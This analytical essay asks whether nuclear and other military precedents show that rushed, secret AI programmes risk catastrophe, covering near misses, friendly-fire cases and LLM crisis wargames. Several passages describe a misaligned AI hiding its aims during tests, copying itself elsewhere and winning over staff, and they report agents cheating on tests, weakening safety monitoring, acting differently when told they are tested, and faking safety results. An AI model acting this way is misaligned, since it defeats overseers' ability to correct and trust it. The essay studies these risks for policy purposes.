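The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as his test case because they looked like a success for the high-reliability school, with no accidental nuclear explosion or war. If the archives showed that the system had worked smoothly, that would be strong evidence against Perrow's theory. Instead, Sagan found a long list of near misses, many from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

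One false alarm began when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which was probably a bear. The sabotage alarm also sounded at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles and were ready to take off when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights to stop them. At Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, crews rushing to get the first Minuteman missiles ready bypassed safeguards in a way that could have let them launch without orders from above.

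The 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, was Sagan's best example of a safety measure that created a new danger. The bomber was there to watch an early-warning radar, so that headquarters could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a breakdown. If the bombs had exploded near the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it would in a real attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this.

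Sagan also found that the military learned less from these events than high-reliability theory predicts. Officers protected their units from blame, and secrecy kept reports from people who could have used them. The Berkeley group had seen strong discipline and a shared culture as advantages, but Sagan thought they could also produce excessive loyalty and cover-ups. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better, although he had expected the opposite when he began.

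La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described how some unusual organisations worked, and did not accept that their findings and Perrow's were rival theories. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. At Volk Field the wiring failed, but someone checked with Duluth and stopped the aircraft in time, as overlapping checks are supposed to allow. A theory that predicts only that an accident will happen eventually is also very hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that not enough time has passed.

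In 2009, the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued that Perrow had defined complexity too loosely and that the Berkeley group had confused reliability with safety. A missile that always launches when someone presses the button is reliable but not necessarily safe.

Sagan's findings are strong evidence that a clean record can hide many close calls. They are weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable, since people could have fixed many of the faults he found, such as the wiring at Volk Field.

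### What separated the safe programmes from the others

The programmes differed most clearly in whether someone who knew about a danger could make the programme wait. Rickover could, and so can the officials who decide on exceptions under SUBSAFE. K-27's crew could only protest, and Peurifoy could only recommend. For satellite launches, the Air Force has similarly required a separate non-profit company, the Aerospace Corporation, to confirm in writing that a rocket is ready. The Columbia board reported that 2.9% of the launches Aerospace checked had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches, though the rockets and payloads may also have differed.

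The safer programmes also made sure their own people heard bad news, even when they kept it from outsiders. Their engineers could test the technology thoroughly before anyone depended on it. The Navy had a strong interest in safe reactors because its sailors slept a few metres from them and a single meltdown could have closed foreign ports to its ships.

No one can say how much each of these conditions contributed, because Naval Reactors had all of them at once. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that "trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work". There are also few such cases, and like the rushed programmes, they are famous for how they turned out. The Soviet evidence is incomplete. In 2003 Russia still kept its records of submarine accidents between 1961 and 1985 classified (Alimov (2003), in *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines*).

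Changes within one organisation are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because fewer other things differ. The *Thresher* and its successors belonged to the US Navy and faced the same rival, and losses fell sharply after the Navy changed its rules. But the Soviet Navy improved too, without an equivalent of Rickover. Its first generation of nuclear submarines accounts for 82 of the 110 incidents that Reistad and Ølgaard reviewed. They attribute much of the later decline to better designs, growing experience and a shortage of money in the 1990s, which kept many submarines in port.

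## How well do the nuclear and other precedents carry over to AI?

A precedent is good evidence about AI only if its cause would also operate in an AI programme and nothing about AI would cancel the effect. Most of the causes in the older programmes were human. Marshal Nedelin would not wait for engineers to drain a rocket, and the Soviet army did not tell doctors in Sverdlovsk what they were treating. An AI programme can also have impatient commanders and secretive officials, so the differences between software and plutonium are not enough to dismiss the comparison. A difference between the technologies matters if it changes what people are tempted to do or how much harm follows.

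The nuclear precedent seems to carry over at least in the reasons people give for building a dangerous technology. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looked in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for why physicists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to arguments AI developers make today. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and thinks such comparisons can inform policy even where the technologies differ.

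### What the critics object to

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. On command and control, she notes that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. The head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model that might harm millions, but that harm would come later, through people who misuse the model. Gibbons quotes two writers in *Foreign Affairs* who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful capability that people can use widely and improve.

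She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. A military takeover of AI would take decisions away from company chief executives, but American nuclear practice gives little assurance that more than one person would then make them.

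Other critics worry about how the comparison affects officials' thinking. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. It compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter instead, in which harm spreads from one system to another. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the order creating the Genesis Mission, supposedly a scientific programme, likened it to the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb, rather than to Apollo or the Human Genome Project.

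These critics mostly object to comparing AI to the bomb or using the bomb's development as a model to copy. People who fear a rushed AI programme use the Manhattan Project as a warning, and the criticisms often support their case. If AI is not much like a bomb, a government that races as though it were may take great risks for an advantage that does not exist.

### Would AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

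The political scientist James Fearon doubts that there is such a prize. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2% of China's population, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that security, AI would have to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets.

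An attacker would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store at about the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If 1,000 separate steps each had a 99.9% chance of success (the numbers are invented), the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 37%. The defender could lower it further by using decoys or by choosing routes by coin toss, which no machine could predict. Fearon suggests that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the shielded country, as traffickers already do with drugs.

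Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the nuclear analogy imperfect but accepts that superintelligence could give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with two Carnegie Endowment researchers, says some theorists think AI could defeat a nuclear force, for example by disabling the networks that pass on launch orders. Fearon replies that states can disconnect those networks from outside systems. He admits he has no answer if AI could manipulate the people who run them, but adds that nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry.

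He argues convincingly against the prospect of a sudden, reliable knockout, but his argument leaves room for a lesser advantage that might still frighten a rival in a crisis. He expects states to respond to such an advantage with costly and perhaps dangerous new weapons. If he is right, a government that races for a decisive AI system is probably making a mistake, but governments act on what they believe, and the belief in a missile gap that did not exist had real consequences. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that the fear of a disarming attack could provoke a war even if such an attack were impossible.

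Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. The limits he describes would also constrain such a system, but it could do terrible harm without defeating a nuclear power. He expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons.

### Which differences matter?

Faults in AI are easier to fix than faults in the older technologies if people notice them, but do more harm if people miss them. Engineers can correct software and send the new version to every user within hours, whereas the mud along the Techa River is still radioactive. But a correction can come too late. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a flight-control program acted on readings from one faulty sensor. Boeing started to rewrite the program, but a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019,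 before the new version was ready. The two crashes killed 346 people. Developers may also release a system sooner if they expect to fix its faults later.

AI's many civilian uses help people find its faults. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that most uses of AI are commercial. Millions of customers tried chatbots before most soldiers did, whereas hardly anyone outside the bomb projects saw the early reactors. But customers cannot test a model that only the armed forces have, and office work may never expose the faults that matter in battle.

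AI's civilian uses also make restraint harder to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They would rather have leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

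AI models are easier to copy than nuclear technology, and this has mixed effects. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that outsiders can see reactors and fuel being moved, but nobody can recall a model after its open release. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) adds that export controls have worked far worse on digital goods than on physical ones. Easy copying reduces the advantage of being first, but fear of theft encourages secrecy, and copying spreads faults. Only one tank exploded at Mayak, whereas an army that runs the same model in 1,000 places has the same flaw in all of them, and a second copy that checks the first will probably miss the same errors.

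The lack of a settled theory makes AI more dangerous. Physicists could answer Teller's question about igniting the air because they understood how hot gas gains and loses energy. No comparable theory predicts how an AI system will behave in conditions its testers did not try. The rule Compton recalled required a firm conclusion that the danger was not real. Under a similar rule, a laboratory close to superintelligence would probably have to stop, because its researchers could not reach that conclusion. A government in a race would be more likely to abandon the rule than to stop.

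Older hazards, such as reactors, also never tried to evade their safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West treat talk of AI systems with their own intentions as speculation, but Paul Scharre noted that some systems have already schemed in tests. Safeguards designed for equipment failure and human error might fail against a capable system that schemed outside a test. The safety record of naval reactors is poor evidence about that danger, whichever side cites it. Closer comparisons are germs, because they can multiply, and spies, who hide what they are doing.

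Finally, private companies lead AI development. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that they have most of the investment and intellectual property, whereas the Manhattan Project was a government effort. The United States would not have had a bomb in 1945 without Roosevelt's funding, but if a president kept the armed forces out of AI, several companies would still be racing one another. The Manhattan Project precedent therefore exaggerates how much of the danger a government could avoid by staying out.

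The nuclear precedent may also exaggerate what a crash programme can achieve. The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb came from decades of open science and close cooperation with Britain, and that the project itself took up only the last three years. A secret AI programme could draw on published research for a while, but might slow down if it cut itself off from new work.

### Was the nuclear state more careful?

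Khlaaf and Myers West use the nuclear comparison to criticise AI companies for being less careful than the United States was with nuclear technology. American engineers set formal limits on risk during a real arms race, whereas the companies now cite an arms race with China as a reason not to have such limits.

In the older method, a society first sets a numerical limit on the risk it will accept in return for a benefit. Engineers then write a safety case to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays within that limit. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit and a stricter design target of one death a year per 100 million people, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. (The paper also gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million, which is ten times higher.) Other industries use similar numbers. At the strictest of four standard levels,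 a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have kept this method's terms but changed their meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, refers to a target based on a safety case, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target that society has already set. Other proposals would have developers argue that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or stating an acceptable probability. Companies also test general abilities, such as solving puzzles, but a high score does not show that a model can tell a soldier from a farmer. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify each aircraft design against requirements for that type.

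They think the Pentagon has picked up the same habit. Its Task Force Lima was meant to create a way of evaluating generative AI for defence, but it too tested general capabilities, and it was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Their example of a bad system in use is an Israeli program that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It made no allowance for phones that were switched off or for children who had none. Such errors accumulate when one program feeds another. If three programs in a row are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73% of the time.

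The contrast is fair, but it overstates how careful the nuclear state was in its early decades. The one-in-a-million standard for accidental nuclear explosions dates from 1968, and the first version of the military's MIL-STD-882 and Starr's best-known paper on acceptable risk both date from 1969. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals for power stations only in 1986. The Manhattan Project had no such limits, and Mayak ignored the ones it had. Formal limits came after two decades of accidents, and even then the US armed forces took many years to retire weapons that were less safe than newer designs. An AI company could reply that its industry is young and will develop limits too, but they may come too late if the first serious accident is irreversible.

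Limits designed for power stations also need changes before they can be applied to catastrophes. Taken literally, Starr's upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people would permit a project with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone. Engineers therefore also set limits on "societal risk", the chance of a single event with many deaths. Even Starr's limit would rule out the bet in Katzke and Futerman's example, where a government accepts a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. If losing control meant human extinction within a year, the risk would be 1,000 times the limit.

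Limits on failure rates would be practical now for many military uses of AI. To show with 95% confidence that a target-recognition program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, which would be slow and expensive but possible. Nobody could run such trials on a system that might behave well until it had the power to resist correction, because a realistic trial would have to give it that power.

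Khlaaf and Myers West think speculation about extinction helps to justify a race. Some advocates of racing do cite the risk of extinction, but Katzke and Futerman conclude from the same fear that nobody should race. The case for numerical limits does not depend on who is right about extinction, because a faulty targeting program can kill people even if superintelligence is never built.

### Famous accidents and missing ones

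To judge from the famous military accidents how dangerous haste is, we need to know how many rushed programmes had no accidents. Six disasters would be strong evidence that haste is dangerous if there had been ten rushed programmes, but much weaker evidence if there had been 1,000. Hardly anyone writes books about the rushed programmes in which nothing went wrong, so they are easy to overlook.

Civilian industries have had terrible accidents too. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked about 40 tons of poisonous gas. The leak killed at least 3,800 people, and by some estimates several times as many, far more than any of the military accidents killed at once. The plant's managers were not racing a foreign enemy, but the plant was losing money, and they had turned off the refrigeration that was supposed to keep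 the chemical stable.

In January 1986 NASA, a civilian agency, launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning, although engineers at the company that made its boosters had warned that the rubber seals might fail. All seven crew members died. Boeing hurried the development of the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, left the new flight-control program out of the pilots' manual, and did much of the safety certification itself on behalf of the regulator. Commercial competition can evidently produce haste, secrecy and self-approval without military involvement. These cases support the view that such conditions are dangerous, but they weaken the claim that military direction is especially to blame.

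Survival distorts the record in the opposite direction, because nobody would be here to count a weapons programme that had killed everyone. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk of extinction since 1945 was 1% or 50%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers dispute how much it matters, since survival was still more likely if the risk was low. The effect has little bearing on smaller disasters. An accidental nuclear explosion at Goldsboro would have left plenty of people to record it, so the lack of one is evidence about the safety of the bombs.

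### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair test would start with a full list of military and civilian programmes that used similar technology in the same period, including the uneventful ones. Researchers would then compare accidents per year of operation or hour of flight, using the same definition of an accident for both groups. The US military's most serious class of aircraft accident, for example, includes some that injure nobody but cause millions of dollars of damage. Researchers would also have to allow for secrecy and for the difficulty of the work, because a fighter pilot practising combat takes risks that an airline pilot does not.

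Nuclear reactors come closest to meeting these conditions, and the results are mixed. American power stations have had at least two partial meltdowns, while the US Navy has reported no reactor accidents over more reactor-years. The Soviet navy had many reactor accidents, but the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power station did more harm than all of them. Chernobyl is also hard to classify as civilian or military. It supplied civilian electricity, but its design descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and officials had kept its operators from learning about an earlier accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

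Serious accidents are also too rare to settle the question quickly. Suppose civilian programmes have one serious accident in every 1,000 years of operation and military programmes have two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 23,000 years of operation from each group. All the world's nuclear power stations have accumulated only a little over 20,000. Frontier AI companies have a few dozen years between them, almost none under military direction. Researchers will therefore have to judge military direction by how it affects particular decisions, such as whether a failed test delays a launch.

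## How could rushed military AI end in catastrophe?

A military programme that launched an AI system after a failed test would usually not cause a catastrophe. The system might work well enough, or fail in a way that hurt few people. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study how military AI could contribute to global catastrophes, define these as disasters that kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They doubt that swarms of armed drones will cause one soon, because existing weapons can kill on that scale more cheaply. They worry more about AI in and around nuclear forces. Their analysis covers present and near-future systems, so it leaves out the danger that a project builds a far more capable system and cannot control it.

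### A secret project loses control

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how an American national project could lose control of its AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI and expects any superintelligence built soon to escape control by default. The paper also rates this risk as high under private competition, so its scenario is not evidence that companies would do better.

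In the scenario, the government takes increasing control of American AI development, and the project starts using AI to do AI research. For this to end in disaster, the AI must first be good enough at research to greatly speed up its own development. That may not happen, because the project could run out of computing power, or each round of automated research could bring a smaller gain than the last, which would give people time to study each new model.

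As AI development speeds up, safety work must fall behind. If, for illustration, the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the fourth takes only six weeks, less time than a two-month safety review. A project with a six-month lead could pause for three such reviews before its rival caught up. The paper recommends preparing a list of safety experiments in advance, so that automated researchers can start on them as soon as they are capable. The project could also aim for one particular military capability and stop there, instead of building the most intelligent system it can.

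For a catastrophe of this kind, the system must also end up with goals its developers did not intend. Haste matters most if alignment is fairly easy but still takes time, because a rushed project could then fail where a patient one would succeed. If alignment is very hard, a few extra months would not prevent unintended goals, and only a long halt might.

Next, the system must pass its tests. An AI with unintended goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still retrain it. Testers could set traps in which the AI seems able to misbehave unseen, and engineers could avoid designs that reason in a form people cannot read. These precautions take time or reduce performance.

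For this to end in catastrophe, leaders must then give the system real power. They would be tempted to, because a decisive advantage comes from using the system, for example to design weapons or break into a rival's networks. Under a more cautious plan, engineers would first rely on evidence that the AI could not do serious harm, and later on controls that would contain it if it tried. They would trust its intentions only after gathering separate evidence about them.

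Finally, for a catastrophe to happen, people must notice the problem too late to act, perhaps because the system has already copied itself elsewhere or won over some of the staff. Before that point, centralisation would help, because a government with few developers to deal with could quickly stop most of the country's frontier work.

### What tests show about misconduct

Nobody has seen an AI system take control from its developers, but researchers regularly see AI agents break rules to finish a task. The security start-up Gray Swan reported in December 2026 that agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Misconduct also happens outside tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

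Even the lowest of these rates matters when an organisation runs many agents. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks will cheat an average of eight times in 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it never cheats is about 0.03% (0.992^1,000). To have a 90% chance of no cheating in 1,000 tasks, the rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

Copies of one model tend to fail in the same circumstances, so real tasks are not fully independent. This makes a run with no failures more likely than calculated.

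Cheating in a test is far from catastrophe. An agent that edits a test so that its faulty program passes has no plan to take over, and most such failures would waste only a few hours of someone's time. If one cheat in 100 disabled a real safeguard and people missed one in 100 of those, there would be one undetected case in every 1.25 million tasks, and even that would usually do little harm.

The risk is greater in a project that has automated its research, because AI agents would also be doing the safety work. An agent could fake the result of a safety experiment and make a dangerous successor look safe. A government could reduce this risk by having people repeat the most important experiments, if it was willing to accept the delay.

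### An error turns into a war

A catastrophe could also begin with a much less capable system. Armed forces are already adopting models quickly for targeting and cyber operations, and might later use them to help interpret warnings of a nuclear attack. An error would have to get past several barriers to start a nuclear war.

| Step | What must go wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Commanders rely on a model before they know how it fails | Using it first where errors are easy to reverse |
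| Error | The model misreads a radar track, a message or a network | A second check with different sensors and software |
| Approval | The person in charge accepts the result | Practice at spotting errors, and time to look |
| Misreading | The other side thinks the action was deliberate | A hotline and a quick, believable explanation |
| Escalation | Each side responds with something stronger | Leaders who will accept a loss |
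| Nuclear use | A leader orders a nuclear strike | Human control, and forces that can survive an attack and wait |

An AI agent ordered to explore a rival's military network might disable a computer that also relays warnings of nuclear attack. The rival could reasonably fear that someone had disabled it on purpose to prepare for a strike. False warnings are dangerous too. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not fully trust the system and reported the warning as a false alarm. An officer whose superiors had told him to trust the computer might have reported an attack.

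### The Patriot shootings

In the best-documented case of soldiers accepting a machine's mistake, Patriot batteries shot down British and American jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks objects in the air, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. According to Britain's accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), the battery mistook the British jet, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, for an Iraqi anti-radar missile. The jet's identification system had failed, and the Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise it.

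Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that between these two shootings, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter as a target, and the fighter attacked the radar. A machine's error led two units on the same side to treat each other as enemies. They had a common commander who could sort out the mistake, but two hostile states would not have one.

Patriots apparently destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two allied aircraft, so almost one in five of these engagements was a mistake. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the invasion, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 missions. A test with a few hundred friendly flights would probably have missed the problem.

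The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot missile system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. But the operators were poorly prepared for that role. For 12 years their training had concentrated on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an Army research team found the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that with a badly trained crew an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system", as Breaking Defense reported.

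Patriot had been in service for about 20 years, so haste does not explain these deaths. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. The case shows that a person who can overrule a machine may not do so, even when the system is familiar. Soldiers using a new model that changes every few months would have less chance to learn its faults.

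Giving people more control is not enough either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Their computer correctly showed it climbing, but they believed it was diving to attack. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines this case alongside the Patriot shootings and a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the USS *John McCain*, and blames flaws in how the military buys and develops software. A terrible mistake between enemies does not have to lead to a larger war. Many Iranians thought the attack on the airliner was deliberate, but Iran did not escalate, and two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

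### AI models in simulated crises

AI advisers might make escalation more likely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of a full nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

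OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But real crises often have deadlines, and anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without one would have thought it restrained.

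The game's rules exaggerated some of the results. Each time a player chose a nuclear step, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and it never substituted a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, counts 46 of these accidents. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and a model deliberately chose the third.

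The 95% figure is also a share of whole games rather than individual decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, so if each had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, about 96% of games would include nuclear use at least once. As with cheating, a model that usually shows restraint can still be dangerous if people consult it often enough.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games show how models behave but little about how people would. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict a war between human leaders. It is less reassuring when an officer asks a model for advice, because the advice depends on how the model behaves.

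Models look more restrained when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would have recommended threats less often.

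The inconsistency of the answers was more worrying. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Small changes in wording can also affect how willing a model is to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", it fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. An obvious safety test can therefore make a model look more peaceful than it will be in use, though this does not prove that the models were trying to deceive anyone.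 The same problem could mislead the testers in a secret project.

Refusals are also unreliable. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine models in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

Some evidence suggests that simple precautions help. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which one model played eight countries. Telling the model to think about ways to calm the situation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested only one small model, with ten runs for each setting, and the countries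 it played still escalated somewhat. The calming instruction also depends on someone remembering to include it.

None of these studies involved real officers using a model in a real crisis, so they can't show how often bad advice would change a leader's decision. Some of the models are also already out of date. The studies still give a military good reason to test a model repeatedly, with different wording and under time pressure, before relying on its advice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that even thorough testers have no agreed way to prove a model safe. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but AI has no equivalent measurement.

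### A rival attacks the project

A national project could cause a war even if its AI worked perfectly. A rival that expected the project to succeed might attack before it did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think fear of such an attack could keep the peace. They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

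Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start with spying, move to cyberattacks that quietly ruin training runs, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states already have good reason to do this, because a rival's project threatens them whether the rival controls the superintelligence or loses control of it. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

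*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* objects that MAIM works only if states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Both are fairly easy today but may not remain so. Security would also have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments in. A secret military project would try to deny rivals the visibility and access that MAIM relies on.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the danger arrives, based on its judgement of what a rival's training run might produce. If it had a 5% chance each year of mistaking ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be about 40%. A state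 whose data centres were bombed might also respond as it would to any other attack on its territory.

MAIM could still do some good, because quiet sabotage that delayed both sides' projects would give them more time for safety research and perhaps negotiation. MAIM would be most dangerous if one side thought it was about to lose its last chance to stop the other, because that side would then have little reason to start with the mildest option.

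### The people in charge take power at home

If a project keeps control of a superintelligence, a few people will have that control, perhaps a president and some advisers, or the project's own managers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists an authoritarian power grab among the ways a national project could fail, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

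Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, an attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this obstacle if it replaced enough of the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders. Leaders could seize power this way only if they gained sole control of the AI systems, the systems followed unlawful orders, and courts and legislators found out too late to stop them.

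Better alignment would not necessarily help, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a usurper. The project could train its AI to refuse unlawful orders, require several people to approve important instructions, and give Congress and the courts records of the orders the system received. Military secrecy would make outside scrutiny harder. The Pentagon has also reportedly asked for AI that rarely refuses. That request concerned ordinary military work, but meeting it would weaken the safeguard against unlawful orders unless developers made an exception for them.

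### The weakest links

The least likely step in a loss of control is that a misaligned system would hide its aims from everyone until it was too late. A project with automated research might run 10,000 copies of a system for months. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing its aims, at least one almost certainly would. But someone would have to recognise the warning and be able to stop the work, and a government that feared losing a race might explain the warning away.

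The least likely step in an accidental nuclear war is the last one, from a local mistake to a decision to use nuclear weapons. States have survived many false alarms and mistaken attacks without a nuclear war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control protects these states only if the people deciding have time to question the computer's output.

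Few leaders would start a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival over what an unfinished AI system might do, unless they were sure that the system would be decisive and that the attack would stop it. A seizure of power is least likely to succeed while it depends on large numbers of people who can refuse to take part, but that protection would weaken as armed forces and governments automated their work.

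## Could a government project be safer than competition between companies?

The US Navy runs its reactors as a government monopoly and has reported fewer accidents than American power companies have had. Supporters of a national AI project hope for a similar safety record. They argue that a government could allow more time for safety work, keep other countries from obtaining its models and stop when a test went badly, all of which competing companies will struggle to do.

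### Would a state spend its lead on safety?

If the leading American company delays its next model for three months because of a doubtful test result, a competitor may overtake it. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety without that fear. He doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough, because once AI does most AI research, he expects the situation to change every week and leaders to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence.

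A single government project could take more time over safety only if it had a lead over its rivals and its leaders chose to use it that way. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, casts doubt on both conditions. Pooling all Western chips would speed up the work and might lengthen the American lead. But China might pool its own chips in response, perhaps more efficiently. A merged project could also lose speed to bureaucracy, and would have fewer independent teams trying out ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

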